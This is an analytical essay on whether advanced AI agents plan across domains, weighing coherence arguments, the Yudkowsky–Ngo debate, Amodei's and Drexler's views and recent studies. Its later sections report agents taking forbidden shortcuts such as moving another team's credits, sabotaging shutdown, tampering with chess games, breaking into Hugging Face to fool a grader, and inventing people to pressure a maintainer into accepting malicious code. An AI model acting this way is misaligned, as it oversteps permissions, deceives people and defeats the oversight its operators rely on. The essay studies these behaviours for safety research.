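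A system could still persist out of habit, having learned "if the first method fails, try the second" for thousands of familiar obstacles without forecasting anything. Yudkowsky answers that hard problems consist of many subproblems, and that training can more easily find one coherent pattern that solves them all than thousands of separate solutions. This is plausible when the obstacles vary a lot, but less so when they are much the same every time. The evolutionary precedent shows that strong optimisation can produce planners, but not that it usually does. Natural selection optimised oak trees and beetles for reproduction just as strongly as it optimised our ancestors, and they succeed without making plans.

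Ngo thought that training might produce only the abilities it rewards. He imagined an agent trained on experiments lasting hours or days that would lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky pointed to Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. The agent he imagined also looks less likely now because developers want systems that can finish long tasks and train them to do so.

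### The money pump

Another argument for yes is that an agent that chooses inconsistently can be made to lose, and that capable agents won't let this happen. This argument is meant to hold regardless of the details of training.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C. It pays $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C. It now has C again and is $3 poorer. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left, so the arrangement is called a money pump.

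Mathematicians have shown that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will behave as if it maximises expected utility:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it rates A at least as highly as B, and B at least as highly as C, it rates A at least as highly as C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will risk C for a high enough chance of A, and will keep B if the risk is too high.
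- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Proponents hoped to find a money pump for each axiom. If capable agents avoid money pumps, they would then have to satisfy all four axioms, so people could model them as maximisers without knowing how they work inside. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) rejected each part of this argument.

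Violating continuity doesn't expose an agent to a money pump. Suppose an agent wants a prize but won't accept even the smallest risk of disaster to get it. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of disaster, and a penny to remove a 0.01% risk. That may be excessive, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays, so it hasn't accepted a certain loss.

Completeness is also disputed. An agent that can't rank A against B might swap A for B, and then swap B for a version of A that it likes slightly less than the original. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a choice rule, formalised by Petersen, that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he doesn't rely on it.

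He also doubts that capable agents would always avoid exploitation. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet their boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences form a cycle. Boards survive this because hardly anyone is in a position to drain their money through repeated trades around the cycle. Someone exploiting an AI could also lie to it or use better knowledge of the market, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

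Consistency also has drawbacks. Effort spent on becoming consistent could instead go to understanding markets, for example, and exact maximisation takes more computation than any realistic agent has. An AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. If it prefers C to A, and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the original AI thinks makes things worse.

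Despite these objections, Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the threat of exploitation probably pushes AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations that they meet often and where others could exploit them. He credits Yudkowsky with more nuanced views than the simple argument, including the idea that an AI might look consistent to the humans who deal with it without being consistent in every situation.

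### Why any behaviour can count as maximising

A deeper difficulty remains even if every money pump works. Bales, citing Shah, describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. If the agent values a banana most at time 1, a carrot most at time 2 and an apple most at time 3, it gets what it wants at every step, even though its trades look circular.

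Any behaviour at all can be explained in this way. Let π be whatever policy the agent follows, and let h be a complete history of what happens. Define

$$U_{\pi}(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is one that } \pi \text{ chooses} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent gets the maximum utility of 1 by following π. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a maximiser by this standard, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls such descriptions trivial. Knowing that an AI maximises *some* utility function over histories therefore does not rule out any behaviour.

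To get a prediction, we have to restrict what the utility function may depend on. Bales suggests that evidence about current training methods, or a general tendency towards simple functions, might justify a restriction. Suppose an AI's utility is the number of chess games won, whenever and wherever they are played. That function is simple and its value can always increase, so the agent could well have a use for resources and survival. But this prediction rests on an assumption about what the agent values. The money pump doesn't help show that an AI would have such values, and the coherence argument was supposed to work without settling that question.

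### Caring about how one acts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes preferences about future states of the world from other preferences, such as those about one's own conduct. In his example, a restaurant customer keeps paying to swap one pizza for another until the first pizza comes back. The customer has wasted their money if they care only about which pizza they end up eating, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI could have both kinds of preference, so it could pursue results while also caring about, for example, keeping people in control.

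The software tests show how this might work. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to the agent, but getting one without making the program work bothers it by an amount d. It then rates each action by

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{action}) - d$$

where d is zero for honest repairs. With d at 0.5 for everything else, altering the grader scores 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47, editing the tests scores 0.45, and persuading the supervisor scores 0.30. Repairing the code scores 0.70, so the agent repairs the code. The penalties in the heroin story failed because each covered only the plans that the programmers had in mind. This aversion covers what the bad plans have in common, including plans that nobody has thought of.

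Whether an aversion to cheating or deception still restrains an agent as its ability grows depends partly on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent values a recorded pass at 1 and an honest repair is worth 0.70 to it. No shortcut can gain more than 0.30 over the repair, so an aversion of 0.5 is enough at any level of ability. But suppose another agent wants to cure as many patients as possible and values each cure at 1. If its aversion to deceiving a regulator is 1,000, it won't do so for 500 extra cures, but it will for 5,000. Greater ability brings larger gains within reach, so any fixed aversion may eventually be outweighed.

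*Absolutist AI* (2023) considers whether advanced agents would learn to drop absolute rules to avoid exploitation, and finds no good reason to think so. The coherence arguments assume that training rewards a system only for the value of outcomes, but developers who want an absolute rule would train it differently. A rule that outweighs every possible gain also violates continuity, the one coherence axiom an agent can violate without being exposed to a money pump (a series of trades that guarantees a loss). The agent may still give up too much to avoid tiny risks of breaking its rule.

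Wording the rule is harder. An agent that won't tamper with tests itself might build a program that does, much as the AI in the heroin story planned to build a machine. If its designers widen the rule to "let there be as little tampering as possible", they give it another goal about the world, and it might tamper once today to prevent two cases tomorrow. The rule has to cover any tampering the agent knowingly causes, without making the total amount of tampering something to minimise.

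Training can also gradually remove the aversion. If a company checks only whether the tests pass, it rewards every trick it doesn't notice. Ngo thought that a large amount of data rewarding obedience could make obedience about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness. Humans have no such instinct, since evolution selected for fitness but gave them other desires. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them desire it. A language model does have a concept of obedience, which removes one obstacle, but the rewards may still fit the goal "do whatever gets a high rating" just as well.

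### One goal or many motives?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects that predictions of inevitable catastrophe rest on a hidden and mistaken assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. In his account, models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing, and later training mostly selects among these personas instead of installing a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the means from the end alone.

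In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to exploit flaws in its training environments, but trained it where such exploits were possible. Claude cheated, and then became destructive in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. When Anthropic changed the instructions to invite the same exploits, the other destructive behavior stopped. If Claude had been choosing that behavior for its consequences, permission to cheat shouldn't have made such a difference. Claude's picture of its own character seems to explain the change better, though a system whose character determines its goals can still plan carefully to reach them.

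Amodei thinks a "more moderate and more robust" version of the worry about dangerous AI is plausible. In this version, models develop many strange behaviours, some of them coherent and persistent, and some destructive. A model might seek power because it has adopted a persona from fiction, without calculating that power is useful. He also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks.

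One critic replied that the behaviour of present models is barely relevant to the argument, because they aren't yet very powerful. In the critic's view, a system without any tendency to seek power would be too weak for what people want from AI, and even if somebody built a capable one, somebody else could build a stronger one that had the tendency. A defender of Amodei responded by comparing two programming agents. One searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned to do the things that produce good code, and can follow the argument for taking over the world without being moved to act on it, as a person might.

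People act both by planning and by habit. Reaching the Moon takes planning, but experts in established fields often see the right move at once, while novices try to reason it out and get it wrong. The critic thought established fields were the wrong place to look, and pointed to settings with fierce competition and no fixed limits on time or resources, where planning is an advantage. Each side seems right about the settings it chose, so the answer for AI depends on which settings it works in. The claim that developers could build a stronger planner doesn't show that the second programming agent would turn into the first. A reader who sided with the critic admitted that Amodei was entitled to ask for a proof of the strong claim that consequentialist thinking wins out, and that nobody has given one.

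Some readers also accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, though a commenter on *On the adolescence of technology* called the accusation false. The word "monomaniacally" does go further than Yudkowsky's concept, which allows for clumsy agents with somewhat inconsistent preferences. But Amodei's remark about means also applies to the weaker concept, because a model that learns in training which methods to use may never search for others.

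Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than Amodei. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), he argues that evolution gave animals many partly conflicting values rather than one utility function. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry, and the sound of a cracking twig can make it flee instead of approaching. Each mechanism reacts to its own part of the situation, and the mechanisms keep one another from going to extremes. He thinks language models pick up a similar mixture of values from human writing.

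He also argues that checking every possible sequence of actions would take too much computation. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player would have to consider $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, to be sure of the best one, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An intelligent system therefore has to restrict itself to steps that seem relevant, and a language model does so by picking plausible continuations. He says that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step.

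The chess figure rules out perfect maximisation, but chess programs beat every human without it. They discard most lines, search the promising ones, and still choose moves by their consequences. A system can also use learned plausibility to decide which options to consider, then choose between them by their predicted consequences. Conflicting values don't prevent planning either, since ambitious people have them and still plan.

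In Heylighen's example of a remaining danger, an AI tries to help a user who is about to lose their job. It digs up incriminating facts about the boss and uses them for blackmail. The goal is harmless, but the means is harmful and comes from another domain. Heylighen trusts guardrails, meaning training to refuse unethical requests and steps, to prevent obvious cases like this one. They may well do so, but the system would then be safe because of its guardrails rather than because it doesn't plan.

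### What each side expects to see

The dispute is easier to settle if it is about behaviour in particular situations. An agent that chooses by consequences and one that acts from habit or character should come apart when someone changes the link between an action and its effect:

| What changes | If consequences drive the choice | If habit or character drives it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual method stops working | The agent finds an unfamiliar method with the same result | It repeats the routine or gives up |
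| The usual method still works but the result no longer matters | It stops at once | It carries on for a time |
| New wording makes the same act look more or less respectable | It does the same as before | It may behave quite differently |
| A harmful shortcut becomes the most effective option | It takes the shortcut, unless it cares about the harm | It passes over the shortcut, even if it can explain it |

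The cheating experiment fits the right-hand column of the third row. Experiments on the coherence of current agents are relevant to the other rows. The same system may well fit different columns in different tasks.

The two sides differ most over what these results would imply about stronger systems. Yudkowsky's side expects the left-hand column to become more accurate as systems get better at hard, unfamiliar problems, because it thinks the ability to solve them also produces the behavior described there. Its case would be weaker if a system did original work over months, found its own way around technical obstacles, and still reliably passed over harmful shortcuts that it understood. Amodei and Heylighen's case would be weaker if learned scruples kept failing to restrain systems as they improved, even where developers had trained hard to preserve those scruples.

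Because of the treacherous turn, good behaviour would have to hold even when the system believes nobody is testing it. According to Amodei, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered the internals of a test model so that it believed it wasn't being evaluated, it behaved worse.

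## Do existing AI agents cross domains to reach their goals?

A single strange action by an AI agent is weak evidence that it plans, because confused agents do strange things too. An agent that chooses by consequences should leave the expected way of doing a task when another way works better, and it should do so more often the more it gains. Write D for leaving the expected way. With the instructions and permissions held fixed, the test is whether

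$$P(D \mid D \text{ helps}) > P(D \mid D \text{ does not help})$$

To cross domains, an agent has to use a method from a different field, not just an unexpected one. An agent that edits a test file instead of repairing the program is still working within software.

### When the honest route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes close to this test. It gave ten language models seven office-like tasks in a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team is short of budget. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks include submitting a job under a privileged account that isn't the agent's own and disabling the controls that are about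 to end a training run. The prompt never suggests the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools.

The experimenters then varied the circumstances and ran every combination three times with each model, which makes 210 runs per circumstance:

| Circumstances | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
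| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

In total, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), but they had permission in 18 of those 86. (The monitoring figure is this total minus the other figures.) Agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs (2%) when the rule clearly forbade it and the official route was open.

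The two rows where agents had permission are the most informative. In those rows, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Blocking the official route had an even larger effect, though its size depends on how these particular tasks work. Raising the stakes had no effect, which counts against the idea that the models were acting out stories about desperate AIs. Monitoring didn't reduce the number of shortcuts either, but the difference between four and six is too small to mean much.

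The transcripts fit this picture. In 83 of the 86 cases, an AI-assisted review found that the agent was using the shortcut to get the task done. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. In 69, it had already opened the policy or another document that set out the limits, though it may not have understood what the document said.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 very likely could have made the transfer, so the difference probably lies in what each model was willing to do.

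In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy, a clear limit in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck each cut this to 4 of 18.

All this is good evidence that usefulness affects what agents do, but weaker evidence that they cross domains. The experimenters had placed the shortcut within easy reach, usually a few commands away. Taking another team's credits is only a small step from running a service into company finance. The study also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

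### Chess games and off-switches

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. The experiment closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of the many ways to win at chess. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often tampered with the game instead of trying to win through normal play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

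These models moved from the domain of chess moves to that of the computer running the game when they had little chance of winning with legal moves. However, they had been told to win, and a model could reasonably have read that instruction as a puzzle in which any method was allowed. In that case, it did not knowingly break a rule.

Misreading is a bigger problem for Palisade's other 2025 study. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, in up to 97% of runs in one setting. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, replied that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting.

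Palisade later found that some models still resisted shutdown when explicitly told not to, but the rate depended heavily on wording, including whether the prompt evoked self-preservation. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, ambiguity and sensitivity to wording can explain much of the behaviour. That seems right. A model that takes "finish the problems" as its main order and removes an obstacle is still using a means to an end, but we can learn little from its behaviour about whether it would defy an order it understood.

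### The hunt for the grader

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". The agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another, but many did both, and some went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

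METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

At first, the models' motive seemed to be cheating. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account of the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still named attempts to look up solutions as a main cause.

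METR found, however, that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked and how to fool it. They already knew how to produce the flag for any task, but after reading the benchmark's published description, they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and it was the main motive for around 60%. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and thought that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI also describes the agents' worry about the grader, so the two reports differ mostly in emphasis.

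The resulting plan looks a lot like backward chaining. To pass, an agent had to convince the grader, which required knowing how the grader worked. Records of earlier tests might show how it worked, and Hugging Face might have such records. But METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were mostly hoping to find something interesting.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier and received full marks. This mistake isn't evidence against planning, because a planner acts on its forecasts even when they are wrong, and the agents' actions would have made sense if their belief about the grader had been true.

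Here as well, agents had much more reason to look elsewhere when they could not solve their assigned task. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks before the incident. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part. METR found that ethical doubts only rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human. But in one case, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. So these agents saw that they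 could work through human psychology and chose not to, even though many of them were willing to break into a company's computers.

The 700 agents in the attack did not make independent decisions, since about 95% of them were copies of a single internal research model and they were all reading the same messages. They may also have taken one another's requests as instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another posted "GO". The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

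### From hacking to persuasion

An evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a clearer example of an agent crossing into a distant field. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which researchers tested seven models on hacking challenges in simulated networks. The researchers gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

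Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in their 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

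The agent's goal was to solve a puzzle inside a simulated network, but its method involved a real software project, how the project's volunteers approve changes, and how people respond to social pressure. This case resembles the robot driver that starts a hedge fund much more than the budget transfer does, because the method lies far outside the setting of the task.

AISI suggests that the agent behaved this way because it was persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told it not to deceive people or misuse the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

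AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the episode still shows that it could connect hacking with human psychology, but is much weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive real people. Hacking also often involves deceiving people, so the agent may have read about this combination many times rather than working it out for itself.

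### What training rewards

Agents might also take unexpected routes to their goals because training rewarded them for it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. As training went on, agents tried more often to find hidden files or evaluation code and to probe the limits of their tools, and the rewards reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks this began as a side effect of training agents to work together where they were allowed to.

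But reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, the same 76 written scenarios at each of 16 stages of training. Another AI model judged whether its answers showed reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of such answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after it had learned from preferences between answers. During the reinforcement learning that followed, on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths and coding, the share reached 46.1% after 200 steps and fell to 11.8% by the end.

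Between the first stage and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing such answers and three started. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The early peak is less certain than the final fall, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% at the end.

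The scores measure only what the model wrote. Some scenarios also invite a bad answer; one asks for any steps "humans may not immediately notice". The result is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning always brings out more of the shared instrumental goals, but it doesn't show how the model would act with real tools. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct maths or code gives a model little direct incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, trained with tools in environments where they could cheat and be rewarded for it. That difference may explain why the two results point in opposite directions.

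### Planning, habit or imitation

These results have at least four possible explanations. Agents may be working out which actions will achieve a goal, repeating habits that training rewarded, imitating stories about AI, or following instructions they have misunderstood.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning from ends to means | With permission, agents took shortcuts 17 times when useful and once when useless; agents at OpenAI acted on a specific, mistaken belief about the grader | Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help |
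| Habits that training rewarded | Probing and unauthorised communication grew during OpenAI's training run; models differ greatly on identical tasks | Agents found security flaws that nobody had known about, which takes more than repeating a routine |
| Imitation or misunderstanding | Clearer orders removed much of the shutdown resistance; AISI's agent may have thought it was in a fictional exercise | Higher stakes made no difference in *Instrumental Choices*; many agents at OpenAI knew they were out of scope |

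The first two readings are compatible, and a mixture of them seems to best explain the Hugging Face attack. Training could have given agents a strong tendency to seek a pass from the grader, and they could then have planned how to get one. In one transcript that METR examined, an agent considered an experiment on the grader that might have helped it and the others. It dropped the idea after estimating that the experiment would be useful in less than 5% of cases and might put its own task at risk in more than 20%. However the agent came to want the pass, it chose what to do by predicting the consequences.

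Other agents instead gave up their own chance of a pass to benefit the group. Some let an experiment end their run because the others would learn from it. We would not expect this from an agent that cares only about its own score or survival. Many of these agents already believed that the grader would fail them, so they thought they had little to lose, but in their transcripts they also mentioned fairness and keeping promises to the others. A habit of cooperation from training fits this behavior better than pure calculation does.

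Imitation and misunderstanding explain the shutdown study well and may explain some of AISI's results. They are weaker explanations for the budget transfers and for the agents that described their own actions as unauthorised. But an agent can know that something breaks the rules without having a secret plan against people. METR found that agents put great effort into fooling the automated grader and only rarely reasoned about hiding anything from humans. However, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and says it might not have noticed if those agents had misled it.

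### How long a chain can agents hold together?

Even an agent that plans across domains may lose its way before it gets anywhere. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look more like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or more like random blunders. They gave models the same task many times and separated errors that recur (bias) from errors that change from one attempt to the next (variance). In its simplest form, their measure is

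$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0 for incoherence, and one whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more of their error was random. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings but not all. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

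The Hugging Face attack had features of both. The agents kept trying to beat the grader for days, but also interfered with one another's work, acted on bad predictions and crashed their own runs. An average can also hide rare but serious cases. If an agent blunders at random in 99 failures out of 100 and takes a harmful shortcut in the other, nearly all of its error will count as incoherence.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, approaches the question through the length of tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI agent's chance of completing it falls to 50%. Suppose that an agent's horizon is 16 hours and that its risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then

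$$P(t) = 0.5^{\,t/16}$$

If an agent fails at a constant rate, the task can be no longer than about five hours for an 80% chance of success, or about 14 minutes for a 99% chance. The chance of completing a plan that would take a person four working weeks (160 hours) is about 0.1%. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and one that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than this. Still, an agent that succeeds at long tasks half the time can do very poorly on much longer plans.

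The time horizon is also a poor measure of breadth. A 16-hour programming task may have hundreds of steps that all require the same kind of knowledge, while the milk plan has only six steps but crosses several fields. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly don't involve other people, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could persuade a maintainer or run a business. It also doesn't show whether an agent would use forbidden methods, because it measures only ability.

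Finally, the measure covers one agent at a time. A plan that would probably fail in any single run may succeed in one of many runs. The agents at OpenAI could also share discoveries and hand over unfinished work to each other. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

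## Could an AI confined to one field do the useful work?

A superhuman chess program is harmless, so perhaps developers could build a superhuman chemist that does only chemistry and a superhuman geneticist that does only genetics. If so, people might not need an agent that plans across domains, even if everything said so far about such agents is true. Much of what people want from AI, such as better drugs, materials and proofs, involves well-defined tasks. Aguirre thinks developers could probably train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any such task, because they can score performance on it. People could then combine the results themselves.

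AlphaFold is the best example of a useful AI confined to one field. It predicts the shape a protein folds into from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that researchers had struggled with for decades. Aguirre said in his Clearer Thinking interview that it would be really hard to get this ability out of a language model, so narrowness seems to be a strength here.

AlphaFold's knowledge, actions and goal are all narrow. Its knowledge is of protein structures, its only action is to output one, and its goal doesn't extend beyond that output. Like a weather model and unlike the chess program, it makes predictions without using them to choose actions. This difference is separate from breadth, so learning more wouldn't by itself turn AlphaFold into a planner.

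AlphaFold is a better example of an AI that doesn't plan than of a planner confined to one field. Biologists do the planning. They decide which proteins matter, what a drug should do to them, and which experiments to run. This works well, but progress is limited by how fast people can work. Narrow systems would have to take over many more of the steps to do most of the work of curing a disease.

### A service for every task

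Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that AI systems confined to one field could do nearly all the useful work. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, replaces a single general agent with a very large number of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. The collection would be general because one of the services is developing new services, so someone with an unfamiliar problem would commission a system for it.

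Drexler expected this to happen through the automation of AI research. Research consists of tasks, AI can do a growing share of them, and each improvement speeds up the next. The process could become very fast without any single agent that rewrites its own code. It also keeps development separate from use, so a translation program doesn't have to contain the machinery for building AI systems, and developers can test a finished product thoroughly before they release it.

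Drexler's main example is translation. The task has a clear beginning and end, with one text going in and another coming out. A superb translator might still need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, so Drexler's is narrow only in its actions and its goal, and he doesn't rely on ignorance to make it safe. He argued that if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation only on translating, since anything else would be waste. This is persuasive if the score measures translation, but if the score is a human rating, time spent working out what pleases the rater isn't waste.

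The harder problem is coordinating the services. Drexler wrote that some services would coordinate others. Suppose someone asks such a coordinator for milk, and it can use a chess engine, a payment service, a car-rental service and a route planner, each of which can plan only within its own field. To come up with a plan to win prize money at a chess tournament, rent a car and drive to the supermarket, the coordinator has to predict that the prize money will pay for the car and that the car will reach the shop. This makes it a cross-domain planner, even if it can't play chess.

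If people link the services, or a programmer has written out a fixed sequence, the services remain tools. If an AI searches freely for combinations that produce a result, the system can do things that no single service could. With 20 services, there are $20^6$, or 64 million, possible six-step plans. Most would be useless, but a company that tests each service separately has still seen very little of what the system might do.

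Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" among the matters that need further study, and he claimed only that his model eases the problem of controlling general agents. He also pointed out that a system of many parts gives people more places to intervene, because they can limit what each service receives, inspect what passes between services, and have competing services check one another's work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their own communication channel, which shows the risk of relying on those boundaries. But those agents were mostly copies of one general model, and translation and route-planning services would have much less information to exchange.

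### How far can science go without the rest?

A service that does real science may also need abilities outside its assigned field. In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far an AI's scientific ability could rise before it was also able to take over the world. Ngo imagined an AI that understands mathematics, and perhaps some of the sciences, more deeply than humans do but has no goals about the world. He pointed out that evolution did very little to optimise human brains for science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world, which is closer to what humans evolved to do.

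Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought that people overestimate the gap because they don't know what the two abilities have in common. He compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars. The system may never drive a blue car, and developers might get it to refuse, but they can't make it very good at driving red cars yet unable to drive blue ones. Similarly, he thought that humans prove theorems by reusing ways of reasoning that they first applied to stone axes and to one another. He noted that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and still design cars. He also cited GPT-3, which was more general than the economist Robin Hanson had expected when he predicted that AI would need separate training in many domains.

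Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, since people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind able to see could also hear. This weakens his comparison with red and blue cars. We know that a car's colour makes no difference because we understand driving, but neither of them understood science or taking over in that way. The comparison illustrates what a common core would be like, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

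They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that an AI could prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as humans do. A search program like AlphaZero's could direct the work, and it might not need to be able to reflect on itself.

Yudkowsky considered science a more dangerous field for an AI than mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result, so the AI has to explain its work to them. The AI also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. And designing an experiment is a form of planning, because the AI has to find a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. He thought that an AI that only analyses data collected by others, for example from a particle collider,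 would be somewhere between mathematics and active science in how dangerous it is.

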